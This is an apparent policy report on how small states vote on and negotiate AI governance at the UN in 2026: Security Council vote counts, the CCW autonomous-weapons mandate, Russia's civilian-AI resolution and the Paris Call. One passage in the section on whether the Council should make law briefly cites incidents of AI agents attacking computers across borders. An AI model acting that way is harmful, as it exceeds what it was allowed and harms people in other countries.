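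Denmark, Greece and Latvia, the three European elected members, have worked to put AI on the Council's agenda without saying much about limits. Greece, France and South Korea organised an informal meeting on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Denmark and Greece supported the joint statement that Slovenia initiated on 31 December 2025, which the Stimson Center describes as recognising AI's potential for peace and its serious risks. Latvia chose technology and conflict as a theme for its presidency in November 2026. All three elected members belong to NATO, and all three abstained in 2025 on keeping AI out of nuclear command.

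Somalia's president spoke of digital colonialism in the 2025 debate, which suggests more interest in who owns AI than in how powerful it becomes. For Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, the main guide is their votes on other subjects, which is a poor one. None of the ten voted against or abstained on the Assembly's December 2025 resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, even though the United States opposed both, but those resolutions created no duties.

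The ten elected members could also agree on a common position at their annual dialogue. Panama hosted the ninth in September 2026, according to the Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores' *Canciller Martínez-Acha Vásquez aboga por nueva “arquitectura de seguridad colectiva”* (2026). A shared position on AI would give them influence, since a draft needs at least four of their votes, but their differences over access and alliances make one unlikely for now.

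### The November debate and the texts under discussion

On 24 November Latvia's president chaired an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, which continued the next day. The theme was broader than in September and covered mediation, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians as well as AI in war, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*. Normally only members and invited speakers can speak at a Council briefing like the one in September, but other states can also speak in an open debate. Saudi Arabia did so, asking for disclosure of what AI systems can do, where they fail and what risks they carry.

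Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that it had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technology from destabilising international peace, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). He asked for direct channels of communication to prevent miscalculation and said the countries with the most AI capability had the most responsibility. The only binding instrument he asked for in Geo News' account was one on autonomous weapons.

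Pakistan repeated its call for guardrails and proposed one prohibition, that states must never use AI to target the command and communication systems of nuclear forces. Ambassador Syed Haider Shah described a modest role for the Council, supporting its interest in new technologies but asking that its discussions produce practical results, for instance in peacekeeping, according to Haberler's *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. Bahrain pointed to an informal expert group on technology, peace and security as a way to improve the Council's understanding of the subject. This is a small step forward from 2023, when no elected member took up a proposal for a Council working group on AI.

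None of the news reports on the September and November meetings mentions a draft resolution or statement on frontier AI, but the Council did negotiate over technology in texts on other subjects. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members were due on 11 September to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its references to particular groups and its new language on technology. In October the Council took up the Greek resolution on digital harm to children in war. It also held a debate on emerging technologies and maritime security, which Radio Pakistan covered in *Pakistan calls for responsible use of AI to strengthen maritime security* (2026).

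A presidential statement could appeal to an elected member that wants the Council to say something about frontier AI. It is adopted without a vote but requires the agreement of all fifteen members, so Latvia or Liberia has the same formal power over the wording as the United States. This also means that one reluctant member can remove any firm language. The statement would hardly bind anyone, but it could record that the Council regards loss of control as a security risk, and sponsors of a later resolution could build on that.

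### Counting votes for a general limit

No government has announced a position on a Chapter VII resolution that would oblige every state to stop companies from training AI models above a certain level of capability. The September speeches and earlier votes suggest that members would fall into the following groups.

| Likely position (inferred) | Members | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probable yes | France, Bahrain, Panama | Each has asked for international rules on AI |
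| Possible yes | United Kingdom, Denmark, Greece, Latvia | Interested in common rules or a Council role, but allied with the United States |
| Uncertain | China, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Somalia | Concern about access, or no clear statement |
| Probable abstention or no | Russia | Wants each state to set its own controls |
| No | United States | Rejects any international control |

The sponsors could get nine votes, but that is far from certain. The probable and possible supporters add up to seven, so the sponsors would need two of the six uncertain members. If the four American allies in the second row all abstained, the sponsors would need all six uncertain members, including China, as well as the three probable supporters.

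China's position is hard to predict. A limit on AI capability could suit Beijing because it would restrain the American companies that lead the field, but it would also stop Chinese companies from overtaking them. China also has its own initiative on AI governance to promote. Its position would depend largely on whether the limit applied equally to everyone from the first day or let the leaders keep the capabilities they already had.

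The American veto would defeat the draft in any case, so an elected member's abstention would affect only how it failed. With the United States against and Russia not in favour, thirteen possible yes votes remain. Five abstentions, which could come from the four allies and one other member, would leave eight, one short of the nine required. The draft would then fail without a veto, like the 2014 draft on Palestine.

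Washington would have a reason to seek those abstentions. If it vetoed the draft, it would be visibly alone in blocking a safety measure. Since 2022, under a rule that Liechtenstein proposed, the General Assembly has also normally held a debate within ten working days of a veto. A draft that fails with eight votes triggers no such debate. A small ally that abstained would be doing the United States a favour, and could defend its choice at home as caution about an untested law.

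A yes vote could not bring the limit into force, but nine yes votes would force the United States to veto it publicly. Bahrain or Panama would have to weigh that against American displeasure. Since the limit could not be adopted, some supporters might decide that a symbolic vote was not worth angering the United States. The sponsors would probably learn this while counting votes and never ask for the meeting.

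### Counting votes for a ban on AI-made biological weapons

Amodei's narrow proposal has better prospects. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) describes it as an agreement that every member state could support, while Prensa Libre's *Nadie podrá solucionar esto solo” la advertencia de Anthropic en la ONU* (2026) presents it as a measure for the Council to back. It could therefore be a treaty or a Council decision, and a Council decision would have a close model in resolution 1540, which already covers biological weapons.

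The ban's chances depend on whom it would bind. One version would require every state to criminalize using AI to develop biological weapons. This would need no inspectors and would add little to existing law, because the weapons are already illegal in most places. Another would require states to make developers test their models for this danger and hold back those that fail. That would limit frontier AI itself, though only for this purpose, and would face the same objections as a general limit.

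All fifteen members could plausibly vote for the version aimed at users. The United States wrote resolution 1540. Kratsios objected in September to "new global governance structures", but this draft could avoid creating any by giving the work to national courts and the existing 1540 committee. Relying on national laws would also suit Russia, which wants states to set their own controls. France had told the Council that AI makes biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, and Britain listed biosecurity among its concerns. Bahrain worries about armed groups. Pakistan would probably ask for a clause protecting peaceful use, since Shah insisted in November on every state's right to it.

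Any of the five permanent members could still veto the text, and several would have a motive to veto the version aimed at developers. The United States would see international testing as the kind of control it rejects. China promotes open-source AI, and a duty to hold back dangerous models could fall hardest on open releases, because developers cannot easily take back a model once others have downloaded it. Russia could object to outsiders examining its models. Developing countries on the Council might fear that others would use the duty to test as a reason to deny them the technology.

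The elected members could decide this vote, unlike the vote on a general limit. If no permanent member votes against it, the number of elected votes needed to pass it depends on how many permanent members vote in favor.

| Permanent members voting yes | Elected votes needed | Elected abstentions that would block the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |

If the United States and Russia both abstained, for example, five elected members could block the ban by abstaining too. The five small states on the Council could do this without other elected members, and so could Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan and Somalia, which may care more about access than about biological risk.

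With all five permanent members in favour, one abstention would only prevent a unanimous vote. The possibility of abstaining would be more useful earlier, while the sponsors were still trying to win everyone over. States with doubts about resolution 1540 won changes at that stage before voting for it. This time, a small state could ask for a firm promise of help with drafting laws and training laboratory inspectors, which resolution 1540 does not contain.

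### The Council in 2027

These counts apply to the 2026 Council. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave at the end of December, and five newly elected members replace them in January 2027. Two of the five seats go to the Western European and Others Group, and one each to Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay until the end of 2027.

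The change in membership removes Panama, one of the three probable supporters of a general limit, and Pakistan, the member that has most openly warned against gatekeeping. The other two probable supporters, France and Bahrain, would remain. If all five newcomers were in favour, a general limit would have seven votes and need two more, for instance from Britain and Latvia. The newcomers would matter more for a narrow ban, because they could supply all the elected votes it needed even if one permanent member abstained.

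### Should the Council make law on AI?

France made the main legal argument for giving the Council a role. It told the Council that AI spreads knowledge of computing, biology and chemistry that people can use for attacks as well as for peaceful ends. The Center on International Cooperation explains that, on this reasoning, frontier AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security. The argument works well for deliberate misuse, which resembles the problem that resolution 1540 addressed, but less well for loss of control, where there may be no hostile state or armed group. Still, an AI agent that attacks computers in another country can cause a dispute between governments whatever its developer intended, and the Hugging Face and Australian incidents make that possibility harder to dismiss as speculation.

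The practical case for acting through the Council is that its decisions bind every UN member at once, whereas a developer could escape a treaty by moving to a country that had not joined. Bengio told the Council that no member could contain the threat alone, and if he is right that the danger is imminent, a treaty could come too late. Singapore had made much the same argument for resolution 1540.

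How quickly the Council can act, however, depends on its permanent members. Even resolution 1540, which all five supported, took them months to draft. On frontier AI, the United States rejects the aim as well as the wording. Universal reach also helps little while most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, because a rule that bound everyone else would cover few of the models that cause concern. Universal reach would be more useful if the two countries agreed on limits and then wanted to stop companies from moving elsewhere.

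Washington and Beijing appear to prefer dealing with each other directly. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met on 24 September, their governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Center on International Cooperation describes the outcome as a narrow deal on incidents. Such an arrangement can reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, but small states have no part in it and no right to the information.

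The legitimacy objection is that fifteen states would decide for everyone and five of them could exempt themselves. "The risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all," Dar told the Council, arguing that a handful of companies or capitals should not decide how to manage them. The Stimson Center notes that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, while the technology moves faster than diplomats can agree. Any leading firms in a small state would come under a rule that the United States or China could have shaped to suit their own companies.

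A binding limit could also be hard to undo. If the resolution had no end date, like resolution 1540, repealing or loosening it would take a new decision, which any permanent member could veto. This is a greater danger for AI than for nuclear material, because a threshold that only frontier systems meet one year may cover ordinary software a few years later. A permanent member that benefited from an outdated limit could keep it in force against the wishes of the other fourteen members. The obvious safeguard is an expiry date, after which the limit lapses unless the Council renews it, but any permanent member could then end the limit by vetoing its renewal.

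The case against using the Council looks stronger at present for a general limit on frontier AI. The veto removes the Council's advantage of speed, and who may develop the technology affects too many states for its fifteen members to decide without an open negotiation. The objection is weaker against a narrow ban on AI-made biological weapons, because the ban would extend duties that states already have and almost nobody would lose a legitimate use. Small states could make such a ban more acceptable by insisting on a public debate before the Council votes, as several did in 2004.

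## October to December 2026: autonomous weapons and Russia's AI resolution

In the autumn of 2026 small states had to take positions on AI in two committees of the General Assembly and at a treaty conference in Geneva. In October, 163 states voted for a First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons and five voted against. In November the parties to the CCW, which decides by consensus, agreed on much less than those 163 states had asked for. Three days later the Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian text on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions.

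### The October vote on autonomous weapons

Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that five countries voted no on autonomous weapons: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Of these, only Belarus is clearly a small state. Another 25 UN members abstained or did not vote. Even if all 25 were small, about three quarters of the UN's roughly one hundred small states would have voted yes. The real share is probably higher, because most countries that abstained in the 2025 plenary were large, such as China, Iran and Türkiye.

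Burundi voted no in the plenary in December 2025 but was not among the five states that voted no in October 2026. This does not necessarily mean that its policy changed. The October vote took place in committee, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In the 2025 committee vote, Burundi abstained and the same five states voted no. The plenary vote, which normally follows in December, is a better test of whether Burundi has changed its position.

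The 2026 text seems to have been firmer than the 2025 one, which only looked ahead to "future negotiations". By the Red Cross's account, the 163 states called on governments "to negotiate an instrument". The Red Cross wants a binding treaty, so it would have had good reason to quote the word "binding" if the sponsors had used it. The sponsors probably left the instrument's legal status open, which would let a government vote yes and still prefer voluntary rules.

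The firmer wording did not lose the sponsors any votes. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total seven higher than the committee's 156 in 2025. The number of states that neither supported nor opposed the text fell by the same amount, from 32 to 25, so better attendance could account for the whole increase.

Press coverage of the committee's 2026 session focused on autonomous weapons and mostly left out military AI and AI in nuclear command. The plenary votes of December 2025 remain the baseline for those two subjects.

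### Who was ready to negotiate

A Dutch-chaired expert group under the CCW had been drafting elements of an instrument since 2024. In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was a step towards treaty talks but did not open them.

By then 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They included a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128). The total had been 46 at the end of 2025. It rose by 26 in March 2026, when the African parties made a joint statement that also supported a binding instrument, and by four more in September.

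Joint statements suit small missions because a government without an arms expert in Geneva can easily add its name to one, whereas taking part in the drafting requires someone in the room who knows the text. In March, 49 countries spoke, for themselves or for a group. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria. The other small states among the most active speakers were Ireland, Norway, Panama, Singapore and Switzerland. The most active countries were more sceptical of a binding instrument than the UN membership as a whole. Automated Decision Research classed 13 of the 26 most active countries as supporters, compared with 130 countries worldwide, or about two thirds of the membership.

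| Measure of support in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Voted for the October resolution | 163 |
| Have ever expressed support for a binding instrument | 130 |
| Supported a binding instrument by the middle of the November conference | 98 |
| Ready by September to negotiate on the expert group's draft | 76, including 70 CCW parties |

The 98 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The counts cover different periods and different groups of states, so the differences between them don't mean that states withdrew their support. Still, many more states supported a general call than a particular draft, and dozens of small states that voted yes in New York had probably never said whether they would negotiate on the text in Geneva.

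### The Geneva conference, 16 to 21 November

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference every few years and can use it to give the expert group a new task. Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, CNA reported. Four of the seven (Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama) are small states. Secretary-General António Guterres supported the same aim in a video message on the opening day, asking for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

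Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The parties met informally all week and never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. This account comes from Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Rauf does not favor the EU, which he says many delegations see as disruptive, so his description of Russia's role is more credible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that states had been unable to review how the convention was working, according to Africanews.

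Africanews names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of regulation. According to the Russian news site 72news, Russia's ambassador to the UN had said that Moscow saw no reason for further limits on military AI. The United States had voted a year earlier against mentioning future negotiations in the Assembly's resolution. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction in Geneva, but both Russia and the United States wanted to remain free to develop the weapons.

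The parties reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November, after talks through the night. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to Rauf, the text avoids the word "negotiate", and Russia insisted on deleting "prohibitions and restrictions". The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that the group may recommend a binding protocol to the convention.

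Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, accused governments of putting off the problem for two more years.

The new mandate differs from the old one, though less than Nakamitsu's praise suggests. Until 2026 the expert group could only draft elements of an instrument. Now it is to write the full instrument and can propose making it binding. Every step still requires consensus, so the governments that refused a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028.

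### What consensus did to the small states' majority

In the First Committee, the supporters of the October resolution cast 97 percent of the votes that counted. In Geneva the size of the majority made no difference. Under consensus, a party accepts a text x only if

U(x) ≥ U(no agreement)

where U is the value of each outcome to that party's government. A text passes only if this holds for every party, so the party that is most comfortable with failure has the most control over the wording.

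The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and without an agreement the CCW would have had no mandate to continue its work on autonomous weapons. That was the worst possible result for Austria or Panama, so they had reason to accept almost any mandate that kept the work going. Russia could accept having no mandate, so it could hold out until the text contained no promise of binding rules.

A small state that wanted a treaty could also veto the text. But if Ireland, for example, had blocked the diluted version, it would have stopped the process it was trying to strengthen, and other delegations would probably have blamed it. The veto, which protects states from instruments they dislike, therefore gives very little bargaining power to states that want a treaty.

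Consensus also hides how far each government compromised. Switzerland, for example, had told the Security Council in 2023 that it supported developing prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, the same words that Russia had removed. Julien Thorneycroft, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, said afterwards that he was "particularly pleased" with the outcome, speaking for both his country and the conference. But a president has to find a text that every party will accept, so his satisfaction is weak evidence that the Swiss government wanted no more than this.

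### Taking the negotiations elsewhere

Small states that want a treaty would have more bargaining power in Geneva if they could credibly negotiate elsewhere. They would then lose less by blocking a weak text, because the work could continue outside the CCW. They have several ways to move the negotiations.

Article 8 of the convention allows any party to propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference open to every state must follow. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if the November conference failed to agree on negotiations. In August the campaign counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the draft, and by September the number had reached 70.

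That margin is less secure than it looks, because some of the 47 countries for which Brazil spoke in September might not sign up to a conference over Russian and American objections. They wanted negotiations "within the CCW" and were still hoping for consensus. A delegation that says nothing at a consensus meeting helps the text to pass, but under Article 8 a party that never answers the Secretary-General's letter makes it harder to reach 65. Small ministries often leave such letters unanswered for ordinary reasons. The majority rule covers only the decision to hold the conference. Participants would still have to decide whether the conference could adopt a treaty by vote, and opponents who attended would argue for consensus.

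The General Assembly could instead open negotiations itself by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. When supporters of limits on autonomous weapons first turned to the Assembly in 2023, the Arms Control Association wrote that they had this advantage in mind. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes the talks that the Assembly arranged in New York for 2025 as a cautious step in the same direction.

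The sponsors could probably get enough votes. If all 130 states that have ever supported a binding instrument voted yes, the sponsors could win under the two-thirds rule even if nearly every other state voted no. The 98 states counted in November would be enough unless more than 49 others voted no. Only 35 states voted no in the plenary vote that opened the nuclear ban talks.

The move would also help small states because an Assembly conference would admit those outside the CCW on equal terms, and nearly all of them already have a mission in New York. Negotiators could start from the expert group's draft. Stop Killer Robots thinks one year of negotiations would be enough and cares more about starting them than about where they take place. Its main argument for speed is that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine.

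The argument against moving is that the countries with the weapons would probably not join. A treaty without the United States and Russia would leave two of the leading developers of autonomous weapons free to continue, just as the nuclear ban does not bind any nuclear-armed state because none has joined it.

Moving negotiations from the CCW to the General Assembly could also break up the majority. India, Latvia and Lithuania voted yes in 2025 only after the sponsors had left the drafting to the CCW, and an Assembly text that bypassed it might lose all three votes. Governments with doubts now have an easy reason to wait, because the CCW has a mandate until the end of 2028. Two parallel negotiations would also strain missions that can barely follow one.

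Rauf says the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked, but he does not name them. In Deen's article, he compares the possible result to the Oslo Process, the Norwegian-led talks that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW failed to agree on one. Austria is the small state most likely to lead such a move, because it introduced the Assembly's first resolution on the subject and joined the proposal for negotiations in 2026. Ireland, New Zealand and Panama are plausible partners. However, in November all four asked for talks inside the CCW, which does not commit them to leaving it.

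The best time to prepare an Assembly vote may be during the Geneva drafting. If Russia and the United States believed that a hundred or more states would leave the talks in 2028, they would have to weigh a compromise in Geneva, where each holds a veto, against a treaty written without them. They might still prefer to stay out, as both did with the nuclear ban treaty.

### Russia's text on civilian AI

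On 24 November the dispute over forums moved from autonomous weapons to civilian AI, and states divided differently. Russia asked the Second Committee to approve a resolution titled, in translation, "Support for the functioning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and the ...". Kommersant reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The two small states among them, Belarus and Nicaragua, had not supported the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

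Russia's draft resolution has 13 paragraphs and excludes military uses. According to Vedomosti, it stresses that a handful of companies and states should not monopolize AI, and calls for wider access for developing countries. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports that it affirms the UN's central coordinating role and covers technology transfer, linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty", a state's control over its own digital systems. It also provides for protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, a subject the American-drafted resolution of 2024 also covered.

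Russia's draft concerns who has AI technology and who gets to discuss it. It would not limit what AI systems can do or oblige companies to share anything. China's 2024 resolution on much the same subject passed without a vote and, according to Vedomosti, had the support of 140 countries. A call for wider access therefore does not by itself explain why Russia's draft got only 79 votes.

During the negotiations, other delegations had accused Russia of creating a parallel negotiating process, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue and paying too much attention to open-source technology. The complaint about selective quotation concerned two small states, El Salvador and Estonia, whose diplomats had co-chaired the Dialogue. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that his delegation had removed the most contested passages and taken up proposals from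 several regional groups. He also denied that Russia wanted to split the consensus on AI, according to RAPSI.

The changes did not satisfy the Western group. EconoTimes, which summarises a UN press release, reports that the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the need for a vote proved there was no consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Ireland probably meant the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

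Russian officials gave a different explanation. In the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), Chumakov said that Western countries were using pretexts and that they most clearly resisted technology sharing and development aid. Both accounts could be partly true. Rich countries have often resisted firm promises on technology transfer, but the EU had supported the panel and the Dialogue from the start and had practical reasons to keep Russia from reopening their terms. Its no vote was not a vote against either body, though the draft's title and the tally alone would suggest otherwise.

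In the Second Committee, small European states that want an autonomous weapons treaty sided with governments that objected to a parallel process. If Austria or Ireland later asked the Assembly to negotiate on these weapons while the CCW was still discussing them, Russia could make the same objection.

### How small states split

The known votes of small states follow political groups closely. Belarus and Nicaragua voted yes, as did Qatar, according to the Russian news site Nakanune, which cites the agency TASS. New Zealand, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland voted no. If all 27 EU members followed the position that Ireland presented, 15 more small states also voted no. The remaining small states, more than seventy and mostly developing countries, voted yes, abstained or did not vote, but neither the Russian reports nor EconoTimes gives the number in each group.

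The no votes from Paraguay and Switzerland fit earlier patterns. Paraguay again voted with the United States, as it had in February on the panel's members. Switzerland opposed the Russian text despite its neutrality.

Developing countries gave the resolution less support than its sponsors had hoped. The text was built around demands that the Group of 77 itself makes, and the group has more than 130 members. At most 76 of the 79 yes votes came from the group, because Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted yes but do not belong to it. More than fifty members must therefore have abstained, voted no or not voted. Brazil, China, Egypt and India supported the resolution. Mexico insisted on respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue, which was close to the EU's objection.

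Zambia is the only abstaining country whose reasons EconoTimes reports. It said that developing countries had no secured funds to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027. Zambia is not a small state, but many small states share this problem. The sponsors could, at least in theory, fix the funding gap, which makes the abstention look principled rather than evasive. Cuba stressed that developing countries need a real part in creating AI and writing its rules. A government could agree with both countries and still be unsure whether a Russian resolution would achieve what they wanted.

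Other abstainers may have wanted to avoid choosing between China and Russia on one side and the United States and Europe on the other. Small states could no longer please both sides by co-sponsoring, as they could in 2024, and abstaining was the closest alternative. Without the full roll call and more explanations of vote, it is impossible to tell how many of the 42 abstained for this reason and how many shared Zambia's complaint.

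Few states seem to have avoided the choice by being absent. The committee voted on several other texts in the same batch, and EconoTimes reports the results of two.

| Second Committee vote, November 2026 | Result | States voting | Non-voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade and development | 134-3-47 | 184 | 9 |
| Sand and dust storms | 179-3-1 | 183 | 10 |
| Russia's AI text | 79-57-42 | 178 | 15 |

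About five more states missed the AI vote than missed the other two. But nearly every delegation was present, unlike at the February vote on the panel's members, so the abstentions on Russia's text are better evidence of deliberate choices.

The table uses 42 abstentions, the figure in all the Russian reports. Their agreement adds little evidence because they share the same few official sources. EconoTimes gives 47, but it reports the same number for the trade text and may have copied it from one vote to the other. With 47 abstentions, the AI vote would have been as well attended as the vote on sand and dust storms, and there would be no sign that states avoided it.

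### Who could claim the abstentions

Both sides read the result as support for their own view. Chumakov said that most delegations did not believe the arguments of the countries trying to delay decisions, 72news reported. Only 79 of the 178 states that took part (44 percent) voted for the text, so his claim holds only if the 42 abstainers also rejected the Western arguments. Together, the yes votes and abstentions make up 68 percent. Britain's point about the lack of consensus is better supported because 57 states voted no, whatever the abstainers thought. But a claim that most states rejected the draft would also require counting the abstainers, which brings the total to 56 percent.

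The abstentions helped Russia because they did not count against the text. If 23 of the 42 abstaining states had voted no, the text would have failed by 79 votes to 80. The draft was due to go to the plenary in December, where the same states could vote again. Western governments that wanted to reverse the result had to persuade abstainers to vote no or supporters to abstain. Russia needed only to keep its supporters while the abstainers continued to abstain. Either side could have answered Zambia's objection by promising travel money for the 2027 Dialogue.

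## November 2026: coalitions that small states joined or led

Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, held a summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown the day before the Second Committee split over Russia's AI text. Two weeks before the summit, Bahrain, Finland and Norway were among the first six countries to sign a French-led declaration on frontier AI. Neither the summit's text nor the declaration went to a vote. Governments could sign or stay away, and no one recorded abstentions.

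### How small states pool votes and staff

States in a group still vote individually at the UN, so they mainly share work. One delegation sits through the negotiations, drafts a statement and reads it out, and the others only have to agree to it. But the statement has to suit the group's most reluctant member, and members do not have to vote in line with it.

| Group | UN members | Binding rules on AI | Access to AI |
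|---|---|---|---|
| Forum of Small States | 108 | No common line | Exchanges practical advice |
| Alliance of Small Island States | 37 | No clear common line | Mostly through the Group of 77 |
| Caribbean Community | 14 | Common declaration on autonomous weapons only | Members ask for it individually |
| African Group | 54 | CCW parties back a binding instrument on autonomous weapons | A shared priority |
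| Group of 77 | More than 130 | "Comprehensive international frameworks", legal status open | Its main demand |

The Forum of Small States is an informal group for exchanging experience and does not negotiate common positions. Its 108 members are a majority of the General Assembly, and if they voted together, they would need only 21 more votes for two thirds of all 193 states. The Forum's best-known work on AI is the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), a practical guide for governments that Singapore prepared with Rwanda. The Alliance of Small Island States does negotiate as a bloc, mainly on climate change, but seems to have no common position on limits to AI.

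The Caribbean Community and the African Group have gone further on weapons. But on civilian AI, the groups agree mainly on access, which is easier for a large group to support because every member stands to gain without giving anything up.

A country's votes can also have little connection to its leader's speeches. In September 2025 the Central African Republic proposed a global charter for digital governance and ethical AI, according to the policy monitor Digital Watch. Less than three months later it voted against the resolution on human control of AI in nuclear command.

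### Finland and Norway's call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. Finland and Norway, each with under six million people, led the initiative, known as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, and neither did the United States or China.

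By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, which cites Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology. France, a permanent member of the Security Council, had not signed, but its own November declaration listed the call among the efforts it was building on. The two small states that started the call had not needed anyone's permission to put it on an agenda.

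### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants on 9 November, some by video. The US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The first six signers were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

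Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list. By the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. At least four of the 18 lead small states: Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone.

The signers promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control.

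The repository may be the most useful part for a government like Sierra Leone's, which could read test results it has no means of producing. The duties are also light. Companies are to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a country without its own testing institute could recognise another country's standards.

The declaration does not contain the word "binding" and sets no deadline or limit on what a model may do. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak. The wording became slightly firmer as countries joined. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the Dutch version adds verification. Bahrain, which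 had asked for a treaty on AI less than two weeks earlier, still signed, probably because a voluntary text imposed no obligations on it and did not rule out a treaty later.

### Market access as a substitute for law

Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles in order to sell in the signers' markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This would give a voluntary text some force without a Council decision or a treaty. A developer would accept the condition if

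V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ > C

where each V is what one country's market is worth to the developer and C is the cost of complying. For a single small state, V is almost always smaller than C, and the developer can leave. The nine countries on the Dutch list have about 340 million people between them, and a company would think much harder before giving up all of them.

But the four small states account for only about 6 percent of those people, so the larger members would supply nearly all the pressure and probably decide the conditions. Finland, France and the Netherlands would also need the rest of the European Union to agree, because they share a market with it. The United States could respond with tariffs, which would hurt a small exporter more than they would hurt France.

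The condition would matter most for companies that have not signed. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers were absent from the lists of 9 and 10 November. The condition would do little about open models, which people can download from anywhere. But it is the only proposal of the autumn that could put pressure on frontier developers over Washington's objection, because no permanent member can veto another country's rules for its own market.

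### The Bridgetown summit

More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part on 23 November, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Beforehand, the UN expected ministers from Finland and Norway, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video. The programme did not cover military AI.

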